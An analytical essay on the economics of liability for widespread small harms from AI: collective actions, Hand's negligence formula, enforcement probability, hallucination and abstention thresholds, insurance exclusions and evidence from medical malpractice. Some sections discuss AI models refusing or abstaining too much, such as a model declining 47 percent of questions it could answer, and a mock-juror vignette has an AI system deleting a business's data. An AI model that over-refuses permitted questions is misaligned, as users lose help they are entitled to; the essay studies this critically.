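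Critics also say that funders and lawyers take too much. In the largest British example, a claim for 46 million consumers against Mastercard began at about £14 billion and settled in 2025 for £200 million. The tribunal reserved half for consumers, and about a third was to go to the funder. Defenders of funding reply that without a funder there would have been no case and consumers would have received nothing. This justifies only a reasonable return. Germany bars an action if a funder is to get more than 10 percent, which protects consumers only if somebody is still willing to pay for the lawsuit.

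Low take-up seems a more serious problem, because opt-out actions do not solve it. They make the company liable for everyone's losses, but people may still have to claim their money. When the US Federal Trade Commission examined 149 consumer settlements in 2019, the median share of eligible people who claimed was 9 percent. A British rail company agreed to pay passengers up to £25 million for overcharging, and they claimed about £216,000. Few people keep a ticket for years, or remember what they asked a chatbot months earlier. The obvious remedy is to pay people automatically, which a developer can do for subscribers whose card details it holds. Users of a free service would be harder to pay, although the developer may have their conversations and so know who received the wrong answer.

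Arbitration clauses can prevent a collective action. In *AT&T v Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone the company had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that they had to arbitrate alone because their contract excluded class actions. OpenAI's American terms contain a similar clause.

Defenders of these clauses say that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than going to court, but it would have to be almost free to be worth pursuing for 30 dollars. Some lawyers have used the clauses against companies by filing thousands of individual demands at once, each with a fee that the company must pay. Amazon faced more than 75,000 demands over recordings by its voice assistant Alexa, and in 2021 it dropped arbitration from its terms. Other companies have kept the clause but changed the procedure so that an arbitrator can deal with similar demands in batches.

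Such clauses have less effect in Europe, where a consumer can usually challenge them as unfair. They also do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone whose photograph a developer scraped, or an applicant whose CV an employer ran through a program.

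## When liability makes it worth fixing an error

Besides compensating people, collective actions give developers a reason to prevent errors they expect to pay for. Economists' central condition for this deterrence is that the payments a company expects should equal the harm it causes. If the payments are lower, the company won't find it worthwhile to fix some errors that society would benefit from fixing. For diffuse harm from AI, expected payments are usually much lower than the harm.

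### Care and activity

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. He thought the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss.

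The million users who each lose 50 euros on a chatbot's wrong advice lose 50 million euros in total. If a fix costing 20 million euros would prevent the whole loss, a developer that leaves the error in place is careless under Hand's formula. If the fix would prevent only a third of the loss, about 17 million euros, the developer could reasonably do without it.

Strict liability leads to the same decision if the developer pays for all the harm. The two rules differ in how they treat the harm that remains after reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence can make people careful when they do something risky without making them do it less. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store. The detour endangers more pedestrians, but few courts would call it careless. Under strict liability, the driver would have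 to weigh the view against the extra risk.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues on similar grounds for strict liability for frontier AI. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a dangerous behaviour, Weil says, a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. An English judge once said much the same about cricket, that a club should not play on a ground at all if it can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

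Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that steals or encourages suicide. The reply is less convincing for ordinary hallucinations, since few courts would find a developer careless for releasing a useful chatbot that sometimes gets a tax deadline wrong. The court in *Walters* rejected that kind of negligence argument. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the errors that remain, however many questions its chatbot answers.

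### From 50 million euros to 150,000

Few people will sue over 50 euros. If 1 percent of the million users claim and 30 percent of those win, the developer pays 3,000 people a total of 150,000 euros. The enforcement probability, the chance that someone notices a harm, claims for it and gets paid, is then 0.3 percent. A self-interested developer won't spend 20 million euros on fixing the error to save 150,000.

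An opt-out action for all users raises the expected payment a hundredfold, but the developer still has no financial reason to fix the error. If the action has a 30 percent chance of success, the developer expects to pay 15 million euros, which is less than the fix costs. The fix becomes worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 40 percent, which is the cost of the fix divided by the harm.

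Even that assumes that a losing developer pays the full 50 million euros. If users had to apply for their share, 9 percent did so (the median in the American settlements) and the developer kept the unclaimed money, it would pay only 4.5 million euros even if it were certain to lose.

Legal fees and bad publicity add to the developer's costs. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the financial loss. That is plausible for a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but less so for one over a wrong tax deadline, which would seldom make the news.

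Weak enforcement can still deter errors that are cheap to fix. If 100,000 euros of extra testing would have prevented the same loss, the 3,000 successful claims alone would have made the testing worthwhile.

### Multiplying the damages

If only a fraction of the harm leads to payment, a court could in theory simply divide the damages by that fraction. Dividing by 0.003 multiplies each award by about 333, so each of the 3,000 successful claimants would get about 16,667 euros, and the developer would pay 50 million euros in total.

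A purely compensatory rule forbids this, because the claimant lost 50 euros and the other 16,617 would compensate for nothing that happened to her. The shortfall comes from the 997,000 users who receive no payment, and their losses are not part of her claim. The CJEU's rule that GDPR compensation may not serve to deter therefore matters a great deal for small claims. A court can fully compensate every claimant before it and still leave the developer with almost no reason to change anything.

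The multiplier also has a practical flaw, since hardly anyone sues for 50 euros but many people would sue for 16,667. If all the users claimed and 30 percent won, the developer would owe 5 billion euros, a hundred times the harm. The right multiplier would then have been 3.3. To set the award, a court would have to predict how many people would claim at that amount, and early awards would change that number.

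### When it pays to let a model answer

Unlike most product faults, hallucination is one a developer can avoid cheaply, by having the model respond "I don't know", but the model then also withholds answers that would have been right.

Suppose that the developer earns *v* when the model answers correctly. A wrong answer does harm *L*, which the developer has to pay with probability *q*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering brings in *pv* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*qL*. It pays to answer only if

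*p* > *qL* / (*v* + *qL*)

Suppose a right answer earns the developer 1 euro and a wrong one causes a loss of 50 euros. If the developer has to pay for every error, the model should answer only when the answer is at least 98 percent likely to be right. If the chance of having to pay for an error is only 0.3 percent, the threshold falls to 13 percent, and the developer can profit from answers that are wrong six times out of seven.

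The same formula appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which traces models' guessing partly to the first stage of training, when they learn to imitate text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers choose and tune models by test scores, and nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". With no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, so guessing always improves a model's expected score.

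They propose stating the penalty for an error in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Ideally, they would match the penalty to the real harm, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the user and the use. Damages could in principle supply that figure, since a court looks at how much a particular error harmed a particular person. But a developer bears the full penalty only if nearly every victim receives compensation.

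### What a real fix would cost a developer

An updated version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that gives rough numbers for this. The experiment tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 difficult factual questions, then added a simple check in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The check reduced the number of both wrong and right answers in all four models.

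The percentages of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores. In the last column, as in the formula, a right answer earns 1 euro and a wrong one loses 50. The cost of running the model several times is not included.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Enforcement probability above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.1% |
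| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.6% |

The check would lose money for all of these developers at 0.3 percent, but save them all money at a little over 1 percent. Enforcement that is far from complete can still change a decision when the precaution costs so little compared with the harm. However, the ratio of 50 to 1 is invented, and a wrong answer to a trivia question rarely costs anyone 50 euros.

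OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. A claimant could quote this against a developer that says it could not have prevented an error. The developer could fairly reply that abstaining also loses some right answers, and that this loss counts as part of the burden in Hand's formula.

### Refusing too much

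Higher liability can also make developers too cautious. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 euros in total, 1 to the developer and 9 to the user. Counting everyone's interests, the model should answer when it is more than 83 percent sure. A developer that pays for every error would set the threshold at 98 percent, and users would lose many answers that were worth the risk.

In this example, no single level of enforcement leads the developer both to set the right threshold and to invest enough in improving the model. An enforcement probability of 10 percent would produce exactly the right threshold, because the developer would then bear a tenth of the harm and receive a tenth of the benefit. But the developer would have too little reason to improve the model, since turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 60 euros to everyone together and only 6 to the developer. At full enforcement,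 it is worth 51 euros to the developer.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability mainly because a court assessing carelessness can take into account benefits that the developer does not capture. Those benefits are also the best economic defence of the rule against claims for pure economic loss, which in effect subsidises useful information. But the subsidy is badly targeted, because a developer gains most from it when its answers are wrong.

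Excessive refusal is a real danger because it is much easier to make a model refuse than to give it good judgement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on short factual questions with a stated confidence threshold of 75 percent. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of refusals from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined 47 percent of questions although it needed to be only 10 percent sure to answer.

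The four larger models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues declined to answer more often as the stated penalty for an error rose. But without the added check, all of them scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right accurately. A developer facing heavy damages might therefore stop its chatbot from discussing tax at all, leaving some users to ask an accountant and others to guess.

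### Developer or deployer?

So far we have assumed that the developer pays for errors, but courts more often hold the deployer liable, as in the case against Air Canada. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a formal model to examine whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may seriously harm a client. The expert can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is correct unless the system hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The expert also loses reputation if the client is harmed. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see whether it has done so.

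If the expert is liable, she makes the right decisions about checking the advice and taking the risk. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it does not pay for the harm and cannot charge more for an improvement buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may stop checking the advice because the developer will pay for the harm.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it leads to worthwhile checking. In their model, developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough, which in their numerical example means reliable about 65 percent of the time. It is also always better for activities that are worth the risk even without advice.

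A liable developer may invest less in reducing hallucinations if experts get better at catching them, because it can rely on the experts to prevent the harm. Developer liability can also make experts too cautious. For example, a doctor who knows she will not check an AI system's output, and who fears for her reputation, may avoid both the system and a treatment worth trying.

In the model, making the developer liable only if the expert has checked the advice leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. A court would also need proof that the expert checked, and sometimes of what she found.

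The model assumes that victims recover all their losses and that both companies can afford to pay, which is far from the situation of the million users. Choosing the right defendant achieves very little if few victims sue. In the same illustration, a fully liable developer would raise its system's reliability from 50 percent to about 63 percent. If it expected to pay for only 0.3 percent of the harm, it would raise reliability by about 0.04 of a percentage point.

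A more useful result for diffuse harm is that if buyers can observe how accurate the system is, making the expert liable leads both sides to the best decisions, because customers pay more for a better product. Real buyers can observe accuracy to some extent. An airline can test a chatbot before buying it and change suppliers afterwards, so the prediction that developers will invest nothing is too pessimistic. But buyers can rely on advertised error rates only if they are true, which was the issue in the Texas dispute with Pieces Technologies.

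### Companies that cannot pay

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth 5 billion dollars whose model might cause 200 billion dollars of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds what the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damages if it could pay in full | Expected damages with 5 billion dollars |
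|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

A company that could pay in full would choose the comprehensive programme, which lowers its total expected cost to 400 million dollars. A company with only 5 billion dollars to lose would do best with the basic programme, at a total expected cost of 60 million dollars.

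Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a careful company can hope to escape liability. On these figures, that depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If they accepted the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, since 50 million is less than 60 million. But if they demanded the comprehensive programme, complying would cost 200 million, and the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

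A company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may behave even worse and rush out a risky product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Large developers are unlikely to go bankrupt over a 50-million-euro loss, but a small company with a large database might, as Clearview's settlement suggests.

### Reasons not to look

The developer can influence the enforcement probability. If it wrote to everyone who had received the wrong advice, and the share of users who claimed rose from 1 to 10 percent, it would expect to pay 1.5 million euros instead of 150,000. The developer therefore saves money by not telling users about the error, and it runs even less risk if it never discovers the error.

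Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious faults of liability as a way to govern AI. Testing a model for a danger may help a developer show that it took care, but it also produces evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the developer knew. In the United States, such knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Other industries have the same problem, but regulators often require makers of cars or chemicals to test their products. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their models can do.

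Strict liability removes only part of this incentive, because the victim still has to prove causation. A developer that offers its model for download keeps no record of what people do with it, so the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. If the model had been available only as an online service, the victim might have been able to prove this from the service's records. Strict liability can therefore reward a developer for offering its model for download, which is the riskier kind of release, whereas under negligence a court might treat that choice as careless.

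Rules on evidence can help. The EU, for example, presumes a defect when required logs are missing, so poor record-keeping hurts the company instead of the claimant. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further and impose extra damages on developers that did not look for and disclose a harm, or did not hire independent investigators. In the most serious cases, directors could be personally liable. These penalties would still depend on a victim winning a lawsuit, so they would give developers little reason to fix errors that nobody notices. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that governments also need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

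### Punitive damages, profits, fines and rules

Punitive damages come closest to the multiplier. In *Mathias v Accor* (2003), a Chicago motel turned down an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500 and kept renting out rooms with bedbugs. A jury awarded each of two guests $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Richard Posner, writing for the appeal court, upheld the awards partly on the ground that a company that often escapes payment should pay more when it is caught.

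That was a multiple of 37. The Supreme Court said in the same year that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, though it has left room for more where an injury is hard to detect. A multiple of 333 would almost certainly fail. American courts also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The economic argument depends only on how often the defendant escapes payment, so it calls for a larger multiplier for an honest mistake that usually goes unnoticed than for outrageous conduct that makes the news.

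European courts are more restrictive about punitive damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused in 1992 to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. English law allows punitive damages mainly for oppressive conduct by officials and for defendants who calculated that a wrong would earn them more than they would have to pay. An internal memo comparing 150,000 euros with 20 million might fit the second category well, if the claimant had a valid tort claim.

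Making a company surrender its profits avoids the need to measure anyone's distress. In the example, the developer's gain is the 20 million euros it saved by not fixing the error. But if it has only a 50 percent chance of having to surrender that sum, leaving the error unfixed still saves it 10 million on average. The remedy therefore deters only if surrender is nearly certain or comes with a further penalty. It works better for unlawful training data than for wrong answers, because a regulator can order the company to delete what it built with the data. The US Federal Trade Commission gave such an order in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition.

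Fines can reflect the total harm without anyone having to find the victims. If a regulator had a 50 percent chance of discovering the error, any fine above 40 million euros would make the fix worthwhile. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which is far more than 40 million euros for a large developer. But regulators can only fine a company for breaking a rule, and no EU law sets a maximum error rate for a general chatbot's tax advice. A fine would also leave each user 50 euros short.

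Shavell argued in 1984 that the two main reasons to prefer regulation in advance to liability are that it does not depend on victims noticing the harm or on the company being able to pay. The main reason against it is that companies usually know more than officials about their risks and the cost of reducing them. For small, widespread errors, the reasons for regulation seem stronger, but that does not mean a regulator should decide how an AI system is trained. It could require developers to measure their error rates, let outsiders check them and publish the results, which would give buyers the information they lack in the model by De Chiara and colleagues.

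Such tests are feasible. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examines commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts four points for each wrong answer, so a product does best to answer only when it is at least 80 percent confident. The companies are not told the scoring rule beforehand, so the results reflect how their products normally behave. A regulator would still have to choose the penalty, and one that suits a question about a tax deadline would be too harsh for a question about which film to watch.

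## Evidence on how developers and insurers respond

AI companies have lost too few cases for researchers to tell whether liability changes conduct. The best statistical evidence comes from American medicine, because states changed their liability rules at different times and researchers could compare patient outcomes.

### Doctors after malpractice reforms

Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering. If the threat of lawsuits makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more errors after a cap. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that they did. An earlier version compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found that avoidable hospital injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with caps. Engstrom, who reviewed that version for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new research, notes that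 safety declined gradually and death rates did not perceptibly rise.

Most studies find that malpractice liability has less effect on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk, and none of the seven on readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review pooled subtle changes in the law with quite different measures, such as insurance premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no link.

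Liability affected how much treatment doctors gave. Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates that this immunity cuts inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review with funding from a hospital association, similarly concludes that caps on damages reduced many kinds of treatment without generally making patients worse off. The equivalent for chatbots would be that liability leads to more warnings and refusals but no fewer errors.

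Two other results are more encouraging for supporters of liability. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that care improves when a state starts to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, although caps on damages made no difference. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that birth outcomes mostly improved after states limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full sum from any one of several defendants. A plausible reason is that doctors could no longer rely on the hospital to pay their share. If these results carry over to AI, telling developers what testing a court expects might achieve more than raising damages awards.

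It is uncertain how much of the evidence from medical malpractice carries over to AI developers. Only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, according to Engstrom, and a doctor's insurance premium doesn't usually depend on her own record. People who suffer diffuse harm from AI are even less likely to sue. But a developer can change a model once for all its users and measure the result, while a doctor has to avoid each mistake separately. A developer should therefore respond more strongly than a doctor to the same financial threat.

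### Lawsuits over medical devices

Medical device makers are a closer comparison because they design a product and sell many copies of it. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 of them from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, with 215,483 individual cases in total. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants' rate of new product introductions in the affected category was about 40 percent lower. The rate recovered soon afterwards, and it did not fall in other product categories.

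In a study of 37 mass litigations, medical devices introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones, and the defendants seem to have put more resources into safety-related technology. This is probably the best evidence that lawsuits can make a product safer, though reports of problems also fall when doctors use a device less. The litigations averaged nearly 6,000 cases each, and a developer whose chatbot costs a million people 50 euros each is unlikely to face litigation on that scale.

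For 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration kept reports about some 100 categories of devices in a database that the public could not see. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Most wrong answers from chatbots are in private conversations, which makes them at least as hard for a lawyer to find as those reports were.

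Liability can also drive away suppliers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a surge in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for implants. The surge greatly reduced innovation by the implant makers, although the suppliers patented about as many polymers as before. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position to these suppliers. If medicine brings in little of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, the cheapest response is to forbid medical uses.

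Bad publicity can have similar effects to a lawsuit. In late 2009 the media reported extensively on CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that the coverage led to new technology for reducing the risk. AI companies often face lawsuits, press reports and official inquiries at the same time, so it is hard to say what caused a particular change.

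### Age limits and parental controls

Character.AI announced new safety measures on 22 October 2024, the day Sewell Setzer's mother sued it, including a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline. In December, days after it was sued again, this time in Texas, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it added activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

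The timing of the first measures suggests that the lawsuits prompted them, but the ban has other possible explanations. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies in September, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The ban keeps minors away from the chatbot but does not help adults who have become dependent on it.

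Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. They help only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. In October OpenAI also improved the model's answers. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version. OpenAI had begun work on users' emotional distress before the lawsuit, so these changes can't be credited entirely to the lawsuit.

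### Blocked names and a withdrawn model

Companies have mostly responded to defamation complaints by blocking the output, as OpenAI did when it filtered Brian Hood's name. According to Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta, the company stopped its AI from giving written answers about him, but its voice feature kept repeating the accusations.

At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its model Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it out, and said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Software developers could still use Gemma, which was as likely as before to invent things. Google was already facing Starbuck's lawsuit, but the senator's complaint is enough to explain why it removed the model from the site.

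ChatGPT had falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, but it no longer did so by the time noyb complained on his behalf in March 2025, because OpenAI had enabled it to search the web for information about people. That change will have corrected answers about many people who never complained. OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to make it, since a chatbot that can look things up is more useful.

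### Face recognition, advertising and hiring

Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement in Illinois. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, list the shutdown among the few product changes they found after AI incidents, and attribute those changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The case is the strongest sign that private damages can end a practice, although regulators were also considering new rules for face recognition then.

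The clearest reduction in measured bias came from a government lawsuit, in which the settlement's targets mattered more than the money. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that discriminated in deciding who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled at once. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system that brings the audience for each advertisement closer to the people eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the gap between the two groups had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 percent by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked compliance.

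Publicity has achieved similar results without a court case. In 2018 the audit *Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified roughly 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. When researchers repeated the test later that year, the error rate for this group had fallen to about 2 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon's program, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent.

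There is less measurable evidence for hiring software. HireVue, which analyses video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped assessing applicants' faces, 14 months after a privacy group complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue said the feature had added little to its predictions, so the company gave up little by dropping it. Bias audits result mainly from regulation. New York City has required them since July 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found only 18 published audits. SafeRent's settlement restricted how landlords could use its scores, and the *Mobley* case has not yet produced a public measurement of bias in Workday's software.

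### What companies tell investors

A company listed on an American stock exchange has to warn investors about risks that could seriously affect its finances. If it expected to pay for harm from its AI, it should include that risk in its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used two language models to sort both by type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the incident.

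In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share varied with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| False information, security flaws, fraud and similar risks | 30–42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem, concentration of power | 95–100% |

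Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harm becomes a financial risk when somebody can make the company pay. People whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but no particular person can sue over disinformation. This explains the last row well, but it explains the difference between the first two rows less well, because victims of discrimination often have a better legal claim than people who receive false information. Investors may simply worry more about a product that does not work.

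Risk disclosure has improved quickly. Companies left out the relevant risk in 68 percent of incidents in 2022 and in 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the warnings are often general, and companies added something specific about the product or the harm in response to only 23 of the 1,901 incidents.

The study has two important gaps. It leaves out private companies, although OpenAI accounts for more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It also covers what companies disclosed, not what they paid. A false accusation that ruins a small business may go undisclosed because it is too small to matter to Alphabet's investors, even if Alphabet compensates the victim in full.

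### How mock jurors divide the fault

The damages a developer or deployer owes also depend on how much of the fault a jury assigns to others. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 Americans two of four invented cases. In one, a swindler uses AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

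About 36 percent of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of this shift is expected, because removing one party increases the shares of the others. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user received more blame than this effect explains.

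One participant first assigned 40 percent of the fault to the deployer and 15 percent to the AI. In the second round, the deployer's share fell to 30 percent, while the victim's rose from 10 to 25 percent. If the loss were 100,000 dollars and each party paid only for its own share, the deployer would owe 30,000 dollars. If it had taken over the AI's share, it would have owed 55,000 dollars.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, so that victims can collect from whichever of them has money. They found little sign that jurors would abuse this rule by inventing fault to help a victim. The proposal would help when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victim. The evidence on births is a reason for caution, because if one party has to pay for everyone, the others may take less care.

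The percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. Participants read short descriptions and decided alone, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. The researchers wrote the cases to produce particular divisions of fault, and in two of the four the deployer played no part in causing the harm. They did not ask about the developer separately, because they expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. The experiment therefore does not show how a jury would divide the blame between an airline and the company that built its chatbot.

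### Insurance as a price for errors

Insurance turns an uncertain future bill into a regular cost. In the example of the million users, the developer expected to pay 150,000 euros. An insurer that adds 25% for its expenses and profit would charge 187,500 euros. Halving the chatbot's error rate would save the developer about 94,000 euros if the premium depends on that rate, but nothing on the premium if the insurer charges all developers of the same size the same amount. Most doctors' premiums likewise don't fall when they make fewer errors.

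Even an accurate premium reflects only what courts are likely to award, and insurers have no reason to charge for losses that nobody claims. But insurance can help victims when the company that harmed them could not otherwise pay.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, and policyholders could argue that it covered AI like any other cause of loss. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now adding explicit terms, more often to exclude AI than to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

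The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. In a standard policy, this category includes defamation and some violations of privacy. If a shop's policy has this exclusion and its chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief, the shop would have to defend the claim at its own expense. The exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot, but insurers and employers could dispute whether a hiring filter's score is a response.

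General liability policies rarely cover pure economic loss. Businesses insure against claims over bad advice with professional liability policies, and AI exclusions are appearing in these too. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability. The exclusion applies even when the policyholder only fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

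Nobody seems to know how many policies contain such terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions. She expected the exclusions to spread rapidly. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a divided market without a clear standard. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns that most businesses have not checked whether they are covered.

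Exclusions could make deployers more careful, because they would have to pay for mistakes themselves. A large bank might test its chatbot more thoroughly. A small business that doesn't know it has lost its cover will not change anything, and if it cannot pay damages, the victim goes uncompensated.

### Do any premiums depend on measured errors?

A few insurers do price AI cover by how well the system performs. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018. It tests a model, estimates how likely the model is to miss an agreed standard, and sets the premium accordingly. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to sell policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent, the policy could cover the resulting losses. A chatbot that had been 85 percent accurate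 from the start would not trigger a payout on this basis, because its performance would not have declined.

Such policies reward a company for knowing its error rate and keeping it stable. No insurer appears to publish liability premiums that rise and fall with a chatbot's hallucination rate or measured bias. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has a different approach that comes close. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised 10 million dollars to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

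Insurers have little data for setting prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear. In an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers better evidence, says that most companies have not bought AI insurance. The biggest developers may have to bear most of the risk themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits.

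### Error rates and the reasons to reduce them

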